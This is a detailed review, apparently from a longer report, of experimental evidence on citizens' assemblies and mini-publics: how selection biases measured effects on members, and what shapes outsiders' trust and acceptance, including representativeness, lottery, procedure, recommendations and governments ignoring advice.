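Members of the Good Council were much more likely than unselected volunteers to know how much the richest own, and they agreed with one another far more on how to design a tax on wealth. But they were no more in favour of such taxes than the unselected volunteers, and almost all of the difference between members and the population on that question existed from the start. Anyone who had surveyed only the members and the public might have concluded that the council had persuaded its members to support taxing wealth.

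None of these outcomes measures what members thought of the Good Council itself, so we can't tell whether their opinion of it came mostly from selection, as their support for taxes did, or from taking part, as their knowledge did. The closest outcome is political efficacy, which did not rise. Disslbacher and colleagues suggest this may be because the council was a private project with no link to political institutions.

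Even with the lottery, the comparison was not entirely fair. More than 1,300 people signed up without winning a place, but only 305 of them agreed to take part in the research, so the comparison group had in effect volunteered twice. The council also did not cause the apparent fall in political participation. A survey after the draw but before the first meeting showed that the members were already less politically active than the comparison group, and the difference did not change afterwards.

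Missing answers are also a concern. Only two people dropped out of the Good Council, one before the first weekend and one after it, and the organisers replaced both. But the share of members who completed the researchers' surveys fell from 94% before the council to 78% just after it and 56% in the follow-up eight months later.

*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* uses the random selection of members for a government-run assembly in Lisbon as a natural experiment. Two full days of discussion increased members' knowledge of the issues and the importance they gave them. The discussion also raised external efficacy, the belief that one's voice matters in the political system, but not internal efficacy, confidence in one's own political competence.

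It is unclear whether the Lisbon assembly increased trust, because versions of the study differ. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, apparently an earlier version, found no evidence of an effect on trust in institutions. The preprint of the later version lists higher institutional trust among its main results, but the text a journal has conditionally accepted describes the increase as exploratory. The increase is therefore best treated as a hypothesis for now.

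Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined the results of 100 quantitative studies, published between 1980 and 2020, in a meta-analysis of how democratic innovations affect the people who take part. Taking part in a mini-public changed people's opinions on policy and had positive effects on their political attitudes, knowledge, reasoning skills and internal efficacy. There were too few studies of referendums, citizens' initiatives and other participatory processes to draw firm conclusions.

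This is good evidence that members change, but weaker evidence that taking part changes them. According to Disslbacher and colleagues, most existing studies of such forums use designs that cannot deal adequately with selection. Combining studies reduces random error but does not remove a bias that they share. If a hundred assemblies all lost their least satisfied members in the way the invented one did, their average result would still be 1.6 points. Such a bias may partly explain why the meta-analysis found a positive effect on internal efficacy while the lottery-based studies in Lisbon and Austria did not, although those are only two cases.

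It is also unclear how long the effects last. As van der Does and Jacquet point out, much of this research relies on surveys taken just before and just after a mini-public. Eight months after the Good Council, its members were still better informed than the comparison group and still agreed more with one another, but the other differences had disappeared.

Even a perfectly measured effect of taking part would apply only to the kind of people who accept invitations. Someone who declined because they consider assemblies pointless might be pleasantly surprised if they attended, or might have their suspicions confirmed. We can't learn which from a lottery among volunteers, because people who decline never enter it.

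### Why taking part might raise people's ratings

*Deliberative mini publics as learning schools for democracy* reports that members of Poland's first national citizens' assembly, on energy poverty, became more supportive of mini-publics. Several things could explain this change, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

The most obvious way taking part could create trust is by giving people a voice, as in the experiments on fair procedure. Assembly members get hours in which to speak, while outsiders usually get none. But none of the assembly studies above varied how much say members had, so they cannot separate the effect of voice from the effects of everything else that happened. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues suggested in *Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues* that people may also gain trust in institutions by dealing with elected officials in person,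 but noted that there were no controlled experiments on involving politicians in mini-publics.

The evidence is strongest for learning, since the Austrian and Lisbon studies and the meta-analysis all found that members know more afterwards. It is less clear that learning makes them think better of the process. Besides learning about the topic, members see first-hand how facilitators run the discussions and whether the experts are balanced. Disslbacher and colleagues could estimate only the overall effect of the Good Council, not the separate effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

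Meeting opponents could also improve members' ratings. People who expect selfishness and stubbornness, as many of the Brussels volunteers did, may be relieved to find that the others are reasonable. But *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* describes the political scientist Diana Mutz's argument that people try to avoid heated debates. If she is right, selection will also make members' reactions more favorable than the wider public's would be, because the people who would most dislike meeting their opponents are the least likely to attend.

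Members may also change their minds and end up agreeing with the result. After the Good Council, 87% of its members favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, and 77% favoured the same exemption for an inheritance tax. Their opinions converged, but open-minded discussion may not be the reason, because this exemption was already on the council's website and came up repeatedly in the meetings.

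This convergence makes members' ratings of the process harder to interpret, because most members are rating a process that led to a decision they like. The few Scottish members who disliked most of the recommendations mostly thought the process was unfair too, but either opinion could have led to the other.

Psychologists have also long argued that people value an experience more when it required effort, because they don't want to feel their effort was wasted. Someone who has given up six weekends has a motive to believe they were worthwhile. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies above tested it. An organiser could test it by randomly offering some members much higher pay. If people are justifying their effort, the better-paid members should give lower ratings, since they can tell themselves they came for the money.

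Finally, members may want to please the organisers, whom they have often got to know over several weekends. This can't explain the results on knowledge, because wanting to please doesn't help anyone answer a factual question correctly. The Good Council's members also didn't change their views on carbon taxes, unemployment benefits or tuition fees, though they might have if they were just giving answers they thought the organisers would like. But neither finding does much to rule out politeness on questions such as "Was the process fair?", where the pleasing answer is obvious.

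People surveyed long after an event should feel less pressure to be polite about it. The members of Climate Assembly UK who were still responding more than two years after it ended were as keen on citizens' assemblies as ever. But many others had stopped responding, and the members who had liked the assembly best may have been the most willing to keep answering.

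## What do outsiders go by when they judge a process?

Outsiders usually know a process only from a news item or, in a scenario experiment, from a paragraph that a researcher wrote. Researchers can change the paragraph to find out which details affect people's opinion of the process.

Studies of outsiders' judgments have mostly varied who took part and what outsiders learn about the procedure and its results. All of these studies concern political bodies, not AI, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one experiment, a mini-public lost about half of its advantage when its membership was slightly unrepresentative, but in another, much larger imbalances made no overall difference.

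### "People like me"

In March 2019, 49 residents of Northern Ireland spent a day in Belfast discussing whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. Unionists, who mostly have a Protestant background, want to stay, while nationalists, who mostly have a Catholic one, want to leave. The university researchers who organised the event kept the media away, so hardly anyone else knew about it. Shortly afterwards, Pow, van Dijk and Marien surveyed 1,018 people who had not been there (*It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, 2020).

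Respondents first rated their support for advisory citizens' assemblies in general, averaging 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. They then saw a one-page graphic about the Belfast event and rated how accurate it was to call the members "people like me", with similar experiences and a similar background. The average was 6.1, compared with 2.5 for the same questions about Northern Ireland's politicians. Finally, they saw the members' verdict, which favoured staying in the UK, and rated their willingness to accept it at 5.8 on average.

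Each extra point on the "people like me" rating was associated with about 0.65 points more support for assemblies and 0.57 points more acceptance of the verdict. Someone who gave the members an 8 would therefore tend to support assemblies about 2.6 points more than someone who gave them a 4. Both figures control for age, education, religious background, interest in politics and satisfaction with democracy, and the acceptance figure also controls for whether the respondent wanted to stay in the UK. On its own, the rating accounts for 27% of the variation in support, which is a lot for a single survey measure.

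But a one-off survey can't show that feeling similar to the members causes people to support assemblies. Everyone saw the same graphic about the same 49 people, so the differences in ratings came from the respondents. A trait that leads someone to feel similar to 49 strangers, such as a trusting nature, may also lead them to like citizens' assemblies. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, which would produce a correlation even if the two opinions were unrelated.

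The order of the questions is also a problem, because respondents rated assemblies in general before they saw anything about the Belfast members. People who had just expressed support for assemblies had a reason to think well of those taking part in one, so their support may have influenced how they saw the members. The order was better for acceptance, which came last, but a general liking for assemblies could still have raised both ratings.

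The meaning of "like me" is also unclear. When Pow and colleagues asked how important it was to include various groups, unionists and nationalists each rated including the other side almost as highly as including their own. Unionists gave an average of 8.7 to including unionists and 7.8 to including nationalists, while nationalists gave 8.4 to their own side and 7.9 to the other. Politicians were the only group respondents were unenthusiastic about including, at 4.3.

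So "people like me" may mean little more than "ordinary people". But dislike of politicians doesn't explain the main result, because respondents who thought politicians were unlike them were only very slightly more supportive of assemblies and no more willing to accept the verdict.

### A membership that doesn't match the population

To test whether a body's membership affects how outsiders judge it, researchers have to vary the membership. In an experiment in the Republic of Ireland in late 2022, 1,308 adults read about an invented decision on universal basic income, which would pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and raise taxes to fund it. Some read that parliament decided alone. The others read that a mini-public had advised parliament first. Its membership either closely matched the population, had too many university graduates, or had too many people who disagreed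 with the respondent about basic income. The excess was 5 or 20 percentage points.

Parliament always decided against the respondent's wishes, and any mini-public had recommended the same decision. Respondents therefore couldn't rate the process highly just because they had won.

A mini-public that matched the population raised both procedural fairness and decision acceptance by 1.7 points out of 10, compared with parliament deciding alone. When graduates were overrepresented by 5 percentage points, the gain fell to 0.9 points for fairness and 0.5 for acceptance, and the acceptance gain fell just short of statistical significance. When opponents were overrepresented by 5 percentage points, the gain was about 0.8 points. When they were overrepresented by 20 percentage points, respondents rated the process no better than if there had been no mini-public.

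An error of 5 percentage points is small. More than a third of 100-person groups drawn at random from a population evenly split on an issue would be off by at least 5 points. Quotas can prevent this, but organisers seldom set them for opinions on the issue. So most real assemblies probably have some imbalance that could reduce outsiders' support if they knew about it.

Outsiders usually don't know when the membership of an assembly is unbalanced. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 over-represented the middle and upper classes and people with more education, yet the Irish media barely discussed it. The experiment gave respondents the exact percentages just before they rated the process, so it shows what could happen if an imbalance became well known, for example because opponents of the recommendations publicised it. It doesn't measure how much damage such imbalances do now.

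The result for graduates also counts against the idea that people want members who resemble them. Respondents with a degree reacted to an excess of graduates much as everyone else did, even though it meant more members like them. We can't check this for opinions, because the extra members always disagreed with the respondent. People might object to any imbalance of opinion, or they might be happy with one that favours their own side.

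### Real figures from Luxembourg

In 2022, Luxembourg's government set up a national climate assembly with 60 members and 40 substitutes. While it was still meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and told most of them one true fact about the members, alongside the figure for the population. For example, some read that 40% of members had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. Others read that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population, or that 53% of both members and the population had only Luxembourgish citizenship. Respondents then rated how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

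None of the six facts made a statistically significant difference overall. Respondents who read no fact averaged 6.2 out of 10, and those who read about the perfect match averaged 6.3. Each group had roughly 300 people. If their answers varied about as much as those in Northern Ireland, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a point, but it would probably have detected one as large as the difference between the representative and skewed mini-publics in the Irish experiment.

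The researchers then split the respondents by whether they had said, a few months earlier, that they were willing to accept such recommendations. Among those who had been unwilling or undecided, reading about the perfect match raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4, while the other facts had no significant effect. Those who had been willing did not become more accepting when they read about the perfect match, but they became less accepting when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many government supporters, or too many people who put the environment before jobs.

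The researchers' explanation is that a fact changes people's minds only if it contradicts what they already believed. A sceptic who assumes the membership is skewed learns nothing from hearing that it is. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Four of the twelve comparisons made by splitting the sample were significant, but their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The three negative results among enthusiasts also depend on the same comparison group of 138 people. If that group happened to be unusually favourable, all three facts would appear to lower enthusiasts' opinions even if they had no effect.

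We should be just as careful in interpreting the sceptics' response. Only one of the six facts described a good match, and it concerned citizenship, a sensitive subject in a country where nearly half the residents are foreign nationals. Sceptics may have been pleased by the share of citizens in particular rather than by good representation in general.

The largest reaction came from highly educated respondents who learned that people with less education were under-represented. They were almost a point less accepting than highly educated respondents who were given no facts. In the Irish result, graduates also disliked having too many graduates.

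### Does it matter that members are chosen by lot?

Organisers often present the lottery as the main reason to trust an assembly. Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* tested this in another survey experiment in Northern Ireland, varying how the members were selected and whether they were ordinary citizens. It found no evidence that either feature affected perceived legitimacy overall, although individuals' reactions varied.

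Telling people how the members were chosen did not, on average, increase legitimacy, even though "people like me" ratings predicted support well in the same society. The two findings are compatible, because Pow did not vary how similar the members seemed to the respondent. But they suggest that organisers can't make people feel the members are like them simply by announcing that they held a lottery among ordinary people.

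People may even prefer something other than a pure lottery. *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two UK experiments on how members of climate assemblies are chosen. About 3,000 people took part, according to Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected*. Some read that the organisers would choose all members at random, while others read that half the places would go to people especially affected by climate change or climate policies, such as young people or energy workers.

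The researchers, led by Anthony Kevins, had expected the reserved places to seem less fair, because they give some people a better chance of a seat than others. Instead, respondents considered these assemblies more legitimate. The university's announcement goes further and says that the most trusted decisions are those made by the people most affected. The experiments don't show that, because half the members were still chosen at random, and nobody rated an assembly made up only of affected people. (The announcement also gives the COP31 climate summit, a meeting of governments, as an example of a citizens' assembly. If the people publicising the research can mix these up, many survey respondents probably do too.)

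### Can these results be reconciled?

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The largest gain in Ireland, 1.7 points, came from comparing a mini-public with parliament deciding alone, while Pow and the UK researchers compared different kinds of citizen body with one another. People could care a great deal about whether ordinary citizens have a say but much less about how the organisers choose them.

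That can't be the whole explanation, because the Irish respondents also distinguished sharply between a representative mini-public and a skewed one. But those who read about the representative version were told explicitly that it closely matched the population. Most of the Luxembourg comparisons were between people told that the match was poor and people told nothing about the match, some of whom may have assumed it was poor anyway.

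The Irish respondents had also just lost. Losing gives people a motive to look for a flaw in the process, and an excess of opponents is an obvious one. In Luxembourg, no respondent had lost, because the assembly had not yet made any recommendations, though some press articles had already called it unrepresentative.

The UK result looks harder to explain this way, because reserving half the places for certain groups makes an assembly far less representative than adding a few graduates does. But people may object to unequal representation only when the extra seats go to people who already have an advantage or who will vote against them, and approve when the seats go to those with the most at stake. This would also explain why graduates disliked an excess of graduates and why unionists wanted nationalists included.

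I find this the most convincing reading, but none of the experiments was designed to test it. A researcher could test it by randomly varying both which group gets the extra places and whether respondents have already learned that they lost. Sipma and Jacobs, in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, describe a narrower experiment that should show whether people care more about members' backgrounds or their views. They give Dutch respondents accurate information about how well their national climate assembly matched the population, either in age, sex, education and region or in opinions on climate change.

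If views matter more, AI developers who consult the public may be matching their samples on the wrong characteristics. Huang and colleagues, for example, did not match their participants' opinions about AI to those of the US population.

### Describing the procedure

Besides explaining who the members are, organisers usually tell the public that the members heard from experts, had enough time and listened to both sides. Three sets of experiments suggest that these assurances do little to win people over.

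The largest study, *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy* by Suiter, Saude and McNally, surveyed 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in 2023. Most respondents read about an invented climate assembly whose members reflected the make-up of society. One version said that the members discussed the issue in small groups, a second added that they heard from a broad range of scientists, and a third added that anyone could watch online and send in questions. A control group read nothing.

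Reading about the assembly did little to change most people's answers. Suiter and colleagues asked how far respondents agreed that climate policies are harmful, and that such policies are ineffective because technology will solve the problem. The experiment therefore tests whether an assembly can correct mistaken beliefs about climate policy. The researchers did not ask whether respondents thought the assembly was legitimate, and someone could think it fair without changing their mind about either claim.

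None of the three versions had a significant effect on the belief that climate policies are harmful. This may be partly because the assembly's reported conclusion was that money and profit lay behind many of the arguments for delay. That gives people a reason to distrust those who make such arguments, but no evidence about whether a carbon tax will damage the economy.

The third version slightly reduced agreement that climate policies are ineffective, by about a quarter of a point on the original scale from 0 to 10. Suiter and colleagues attribute this to voice, since people could send in questions. But that version also included everything in the other two, so the effect may come from the longer description as a whole. The effect is also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.10).

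People who doubted climate science reacted most to the version that mentioned only the representative membership and the small groups. This effect was also small and again applied only to the claim about effectiveness. This may be because people with minority views like to know that someone who shares those views took part. But the result comes from one subgroup and one of two questions, so it needs repeating.

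The other two sets of experiments did measure trust. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied the Citizens' Initiative Review, which started in Oregon. There, a small panel of randomly selected citizens meets for several days, questions experts and campaigners about a ballot measure, and writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In November 2018, Már and Gastil surveyed voters about trial versions of the review in Massachusetts, California and the Portland area of Oregon.

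Voters were undecided about such panels, with an average trust score of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A quarter trusted mini-publics to make decisions on behalf of the wider public, 39% did not, and the rest were unsure. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did, the largest difference between any groups Már and Gastil compared. Party loyalty may therefore influence voters' opinions of a panel before they know anything about how it works.

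In California, 554 voters read descriptions of the panel that randomly included or left out four features. Mentioning random selection, four days of discussion or independent experts did not increase trust. Mentioning that the panel had heard from campaigners on both sides reduced trust by 0.04, or 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Organisers consider balanced testimony a strength, but voters may have concluded that lobbyists had influenced the panel. Since only one of the four results was significant, it could also be due to chance.

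The experiment was a weaker test of random selection than it appears, because the introduction to the trust questions told all respondents that mini-publics consist of randomly selected citizens who study issues carefully. Respondents who had read only that the panel was "chosen" had therefore already learned that mini-publics use random selection when they gave their ratings. Már and Gastil also point out that earlier experiments had conflicting results. Random selection had no advantage over letting people volunteer in one American study, but respondents in a Finnish study preferred it.

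*Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports a larger experiment about a real citizens' jury in Finland. In April 2021, 33 people met online for three days to assess the government's plans for cutting emissions from transport, housing and food. Two months later, 2,992 people answered a survey about the jury. Most had first read one of 16 descriptions of it. These differed in whether they mentioned that university researchers organised the jury for the environment ministry, that its members represented the population as well as possible, or that the members had heard from experts. Half also included an excerpt from the jury's recommendations.

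None of the three design features affected overall trust in the jury, measured by combining answers to six questions. Telling people that the members represented the population made them slightly more likely to think that the jury could reflect diverse views and would influence political decisions. But Himmelroos and colleagues tested how four pieces of information affected answers to six questions, and the result for diverse views was only just statistically significant.

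Even having a university as the organiser made no difference, although 80% of Finns say they trust universities. Himmelroos and colleagues suggest that citizens' juries are so new in Finland that people have no expectations about how to organise one. People who are surprised that ordinary citizens are advising a ministry at all may not much care who organises the jury. This would fit the Irish experiment, where involving a representative mini-public made more difference than any detail of a panel's procedure did elsewhere.

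### Reading what the members concluded

Reading the excerpt from the Finnish jury's recommendations increased trust in the jury. Averaged over the different descriptions, people who read it gave the jury about 5.6 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those who did not. With a sample this large, the difference of about a third of a point is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The excerpt accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how much people trust the jury. Himmelroos and colleagues mistakenly call the effect very large and say that it accounts for over half of the variation. Their figure of 53% is the excerpt's share of the variation that the whole experiment explains, and the experiment explains only about 1% of the total.

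It is also unclear whether readers were impressed by the jury's reasons, as Himmelroos and colleagues believe, or just liked the idea of cheaper food. The excerpt recommended cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed artificially raising the price of any other food, which few people would object to. Himmelroos and colleagues chose it partly because the jury agreed with the ministry on this point, having criticised some of its other proposals. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with an unpopular recommendation to find out which explanation is right.

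The excerpt increased trust among people who were sceptical of ambitious climate policy, a finding Himmelroos and colleagues emphasise, but they found no statistically significant difference between its effect on sceptics and its effect on everyone else. So the result doesn't show that recommendations are especially good at winning over opponents, although in this case they evidently didn't put opponents off.

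People can also be influenced by a panel's conclusions without trusting the panel. Portland-area voters considered a plan to borrow money for affordable housing. Among those who saw only the official pamphlet, 54% supported the plan and 27% opposed it. Among those who also read the panel's statement, 36% supported it and 49% opposed it, in line with how most of the panel's members intended to vote. Each group had only about 70 people, but the difference was statistically significant.

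In California, the statement moved opinion towards the panel's view on rent control, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. In Massachusetts, it didn't change how people planned to vote on hospital staffing, but those who read it were better at telling true claims about the measure from false ones. Már and Gastil found no evidence in any of the three places that the statement had more influence on people who trusted mini-publics, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. If anything, the less trusting voters in Massachusetts learned more.

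This makes sense if voters treat the statement as they would a good newspaper article, which can persuade them even if they have never heard of the author. But it means a panel can influence the public without earning any legitimacy, so an organiser can't take a change in public opinion as proof that people accept the panel's right to advise them.

### How large are the effects?

The table converts the acceptance and trust results to points out of 10. The Irish figures are all for decision acceptance, to allow comparison with those from Luxembourg.

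| What respondents read | What the comparison group read | What they rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland: a representative mini-public advised parliament | Parliament decided alone | Acceptance | +1.7 |
| Ireland: the mini-public had 5 percentage points too many graduates | Parliament decided alone | Acceptance | +0.5 (not quite significant) |
| Ireland: the mini-public had 20 percentage points too many opponents | Parliament decided alone | Acceptance | −0.1 (not significant) |
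| Luxembourg: one fact about the real members | No such fact | Acceptance | Not significant for any fact |
| California (Már and Gastil): the panel was randomly selected | The panel was "chosen" | Trust | −0.3 (not significant) |
| California (Már and Gastil): the panel heard from both sides | No mention of this | Trust | −0.4 |
| Finland (Himmelroos and colleagues): who organised the jury, how members were selected, or that they heard from experts | Less detail | Trust | Not significant for any of the three |
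| Finland (Himmelroos and colleagues): part of the jury's recommendations | No recommendations | Trust | +0.3 |

Involving a representative group of citizens has the strongest causal evidence of any cue here, and by far the largest effect. Earlier experiments found that people think better of a decision when a mini-public took part in it. There is good evidence from Ireland that a skewed membership can cancel this advantage, but the Luxembourg results suggest it often won't. The UK experiments are good evidence that reserving places for the people most affected increases support, though the university's announcement doesn't give the size of the increase.

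Reading a process's recommendations has a well-established but small effect on how outsiders judge it, and the effect may depend on showing them a popular recommendation. Descriptions of the lottery, the experts and the timetable have not reliably increased trust. The belief that participants are "people like me" has the strongest correlation with support, but none of these experiments shows that this belief causes support.

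All of these effects come from a few sentences that people read once. Years of news coverage, or watching an assembly's recommendations become law, could affect opinion far more. The Irish figure also applies only to a comparison between a mini-public and a parliament that respondents had elected. For an AI model, the alternative to a public process is usually a company's staff deciding alone. Users might welcome public involvement more in that case because they didn't elect the staff, or they might care less because they never expected a say in how a chatbot behaves.

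## How do outsiders react when they lose or the recommendation is ignored?

In the Irish experiment on skewed membership, parliament always followed the mini-public's advice. Real governments often reject or change the advice they asked for, and only some outsiders get the decision they wanted. Researchers have varied both the result and the government's response to find out when a mini-public still improves people's opinion of a decision. All of their evidence concerns political decisions, not AI.

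### Why researchers study the losing side

Winners may accept a decision only because they like it, so researchers pay particular attention to losers' consent, which is the willingness of people who lost to accept the result.

In a Swedish experiment, getting the result they wanted affected people's judgments of a decision more than who made it. The researchers asked a random sample of 1,001 adults whether their municipality should ban begging. Respondents then read that it had or hadn't done so, and that either local politicians or the voters in a referendum had decided. Those who got the result they wanted rated the process 2.6 points fairer on a 10-point scale than those who didn't, and their acceptance of the decision was 4.2 points higher. A referendum raised fairness ratings by 1.2 points compared with a decision by politicians, but it raised acceptance by only 0.2 points, which was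 not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Fairness did matter for acceptance in this survey, since each extra point of perceived fairness went with about 0.47 points more acceptance. The referendum's 1.2 points of fairness were therefore worth about 0.6 points of acceptance, but a small negative effect that didn't run through fairness cancelled more than half of that. Winning raised acceptance by 1.2 points through fairness (2.6 × 0.47) and by another 3 points directly. (This calculation assumes that people accept a decision because they think it fair. Some may instead call it fair because they accept it.)

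The same researchers ran 27 smaller experiments, mostly with school students, and in every one, winning affected acceptance more than the procedure did. They conclude that a democratic government can do little to make people accept an unwelcome policy by improving how it decides. If they are right, MacCoun's worry that authorities could exploit people's love of fair treatment is less pressing, at least for policy decisions, because fair treatment would gain them less acceptance.

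But these averages combine winners and losers, who may react differently. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reanalysed nine of the Swedish experiments, including the one on begging, and added three of its own from the Netherlands. In the begging experiment, winners were fairly content whoever decided, and a referendum raised their fairness ratings by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 for losers.

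The Dutch experiments are closer to our subject because they involved a mini-public. Respondents watched a cartoon in which their municipality had to decide whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees, whether to spend money on police or on help for disadvantaged schoolchildren, or which of those two services to cut. In one version the council decided alone. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the question, and the council did what most of them preferred.

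According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, losers rated the process fairer when residents had taken part, by 0.9 points out of 10 for the refugee centre, 2.4 for the spending and 0.9 for the cuts. Winners' ratings also rose, by 0.9, 2.5 and 0.5 in the same order, so the claim that winners call any procedure fair is only roughly true.

Losers still rated the process lower than winners did, with or without the forum. Werner and Marien argue that losers are also unhappy when politicians decide alone, so a participatory process should be judged by whether it leaves them less unhappy. It did so in all twelve experiments.

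### An experiment that everybody loses

The Dutch council always followed the residents' advice. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) surveyed 1,309 Irish adults in December 2020 and January 2021 to test what happens when the decision goes against the advice. This study is separate from the one on skewed membership, although both used the same invented proposal for a universal basic income.

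Respondents first said whether they supported the proposal. They then read that a citizens' assembly might consider it and that either parliament or the voters would have the final say. Germann and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of six accounts of what happened. In a third of cases there was no assembly, in a third the assembly agreed with the respondent, and in a third it disagreed. Parliament made the final decision in half the cases, and voters did so in a referendum in the other half.

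The decision always went against the respondent, so it followed the mini-public's advice when the mini-public had disagreed with the respondent and overruled that advice when they had agreed. Respondents then answered three questions about fairness and two about acceptance, and Germann and colleagues combined the answers into scales from 0 to 10.

Involving a mini-public raised perceived fairness by 0.70 points and acceptance by 0.36 on average. When the decision followed its advice, the gains were 0.96 and 0.58. When the decision went against its advice, fairness still rose by 0.45, but the 0.14 gain in acceptance was not statistically significant. Holding a referendum had a larger effect, raising fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15.

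For someone who wanted the basic income and reads that parliament rejected it without a mini-public, the model predicts a fairness rating of 4.76, just below the middle of the scale. The prediction rises to 5.72 (4.76 + 0.96) if a mini-public also advised against the basic income, and to 5.21 (4.76 + 0.45) if a mini-public recommended it and parliament rejected it anyway.

The predicted rating for a referendum with no mini-public is 6.25 (4.76 + 1.49). The estimate for referendums changes slightly once the model separates followed from overruled advice. The table compares these predictions with the average ratings in each of the six groups, which we can work out from a more detailed version of the model.

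| Who decided against the respondent | Predicted fairness | Actual average fairness | Actual average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, with no mini-public | 4.76 | 4.70 | 5.52 |
| Parliament, overruling a mini-public | 5.21 | 5.01 | 5.58 |
| Parliament, following a mini-public | 5.72 | 5.94 | 6.32 |
| Voters, with no mini-public | 6.25 | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Voters, overruling a mini-public | 6.70 | 6.88 | 7.00 |
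| Voters, following a mini-public | 7.21 | 6.94 | 7.12 |

The actual averages suggest that a mini-public's effect depends on who makes the final decision, although the predictions assume it does not. Respondents rated the process 0.9 points fairer when parliament followed the mini-public than when parliament overruled it. When voters made the final decision, the difference was less than 0.1.

Germann and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether politicians or voters overrule a mini-public. They compared each kind of mini-public with having none and found no significant differences between parliament and a referendum. If we compare followed advice directly with overruled advice, the difference between parliament and a referendum is about two and a half times its standard error, which would usually count as significant. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so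 it calls for caution, but it fits what Germann and colleagues originally expected. People may well resent politicians who ignore a group of citizens more than fellow voters who disagree with it.

The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of parliament following the advice from the effect of respondents hearing a second opinion. Respondents who read that parliament had followed the mini-public also learned that a group of ordinary people had studied the proposal and disagreed with them. Some may have accepted the decision more readily because they became less sure of their own view. Respondents in all six groups were equally likely to switch sides on the basic income, so outright persuasion doesn't explain the results, but people can have doubts without changing their answer.

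### Who the gains come from

The gains from involving a mini-public came from people with little trust in politicians. Among respondents who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10, a mini-public made no difference to fairness or acceptance, even when the decision followed its advice. A referendum still had a small positive effect on them.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), a South Korean team, found something similar in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*. They asked 2,083 adults about two invented plans, one to fund a public park and one to merge local schools. Both winners and losers thought the process more legitimate when the local government had organised citizen forums. The effect was much stronger among people strongly opposed to political elites, and minimal among the rest.

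This is good news for governments that want to win back disaffected citizens. It also suggests that mini-publics appeal to people partly because their members aren't politicians. People who distrust technology companies might not respond the same way to a mini-public that one of those companies set up.

Germann and colleagues also expected the procedure to matter more to people who thought the issue important or held strong opinions on it, but it didn't. This is compatible with the finding that a fair procedure does little to make people accept a decision that violates their moral convictions, because someone can feel strongly about a basic income without seeing it as a matter of right and wrong.

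### Why a referendum helps more

Among Irish people on the losing side, a referendum improved opinions of the process more than a mini-public did, even when parliament followed the mini-public's advice. Germann and colleagues suggest that people may care most about who makes the final decision, or may think it fairer to give everyone a say than just a few people chosen by lot. Nearly all adult citizens can vote in a national referendum, so it has far fewer outsiders than a mini-public, which excludes nearly everyone.

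But the referendum on begging in the Swedish experiment barely changed acceptance, which is a reason not to expect too much from referendums. The difference from Ireland may be partly because the Swedish average includes winners, who had less reason to care how the decision was made.

Mini-publics and referendums can also be combined. Irish respondents gave their highest ratings when a mini-public advised and voters then decided, although adding the mini-public to a referendum raised fairness ratings by only about 0.6 points and acceptance ratings by 0.2 to 0.3. Ireland has used this combination in practice, and mini-publics considered same-sex marriage and abortion before voters approved changes on both. In British Columbia, a mini-public's proposal for a new electoral system failed in a referendum.

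### Does ignoring a mini-public backfire?

In the Irish experiment, respondents never rated an overruled mini-public significantly worse than having none. A Belgian experiment had a more worrying result. For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders in June and July 2020.

Respondents ranked eight transport policies, such as investing in bicycle lanes or railways. Most then read invented newspaper articles in which the Flemish government asked a mini-public of 50 citizens chosen by lot how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two of the eight policies. Depending on the article, the government adopted both, replaced one, or replaced both. Other respondents read that the government had decided without a mini-public, in some cases after consulting experts and interest groups.

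The next table shows the Belgian results, converted to points out of 10, beside the Irish results for decisions by parliament. Each figure is the difference from a decision with no mini-public.

| | Ireland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Fairness, advice rejected | +0.3 (not significant) | −1.1 |
| Acceptance, advice rejected | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |

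The experiments produced similar results when a government followed the advice, but when it didn't, the results differed by more than chance would explain. In Belgium, a government that consulted citizens and then ignored them did worse than one that never consulted them. Van Dijk and Lefevere found much the same when they compared the mini-public with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups.

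Ignoring the mini-public also reduced trust in the Flemish government by about 0.4 points out of 10, both in general and on transport. Following it raised trust on transport by about 0.3 points but had no clear effect on general trust. A government may therefore lose more trust by ignoring a mini-public than it gains by following one.

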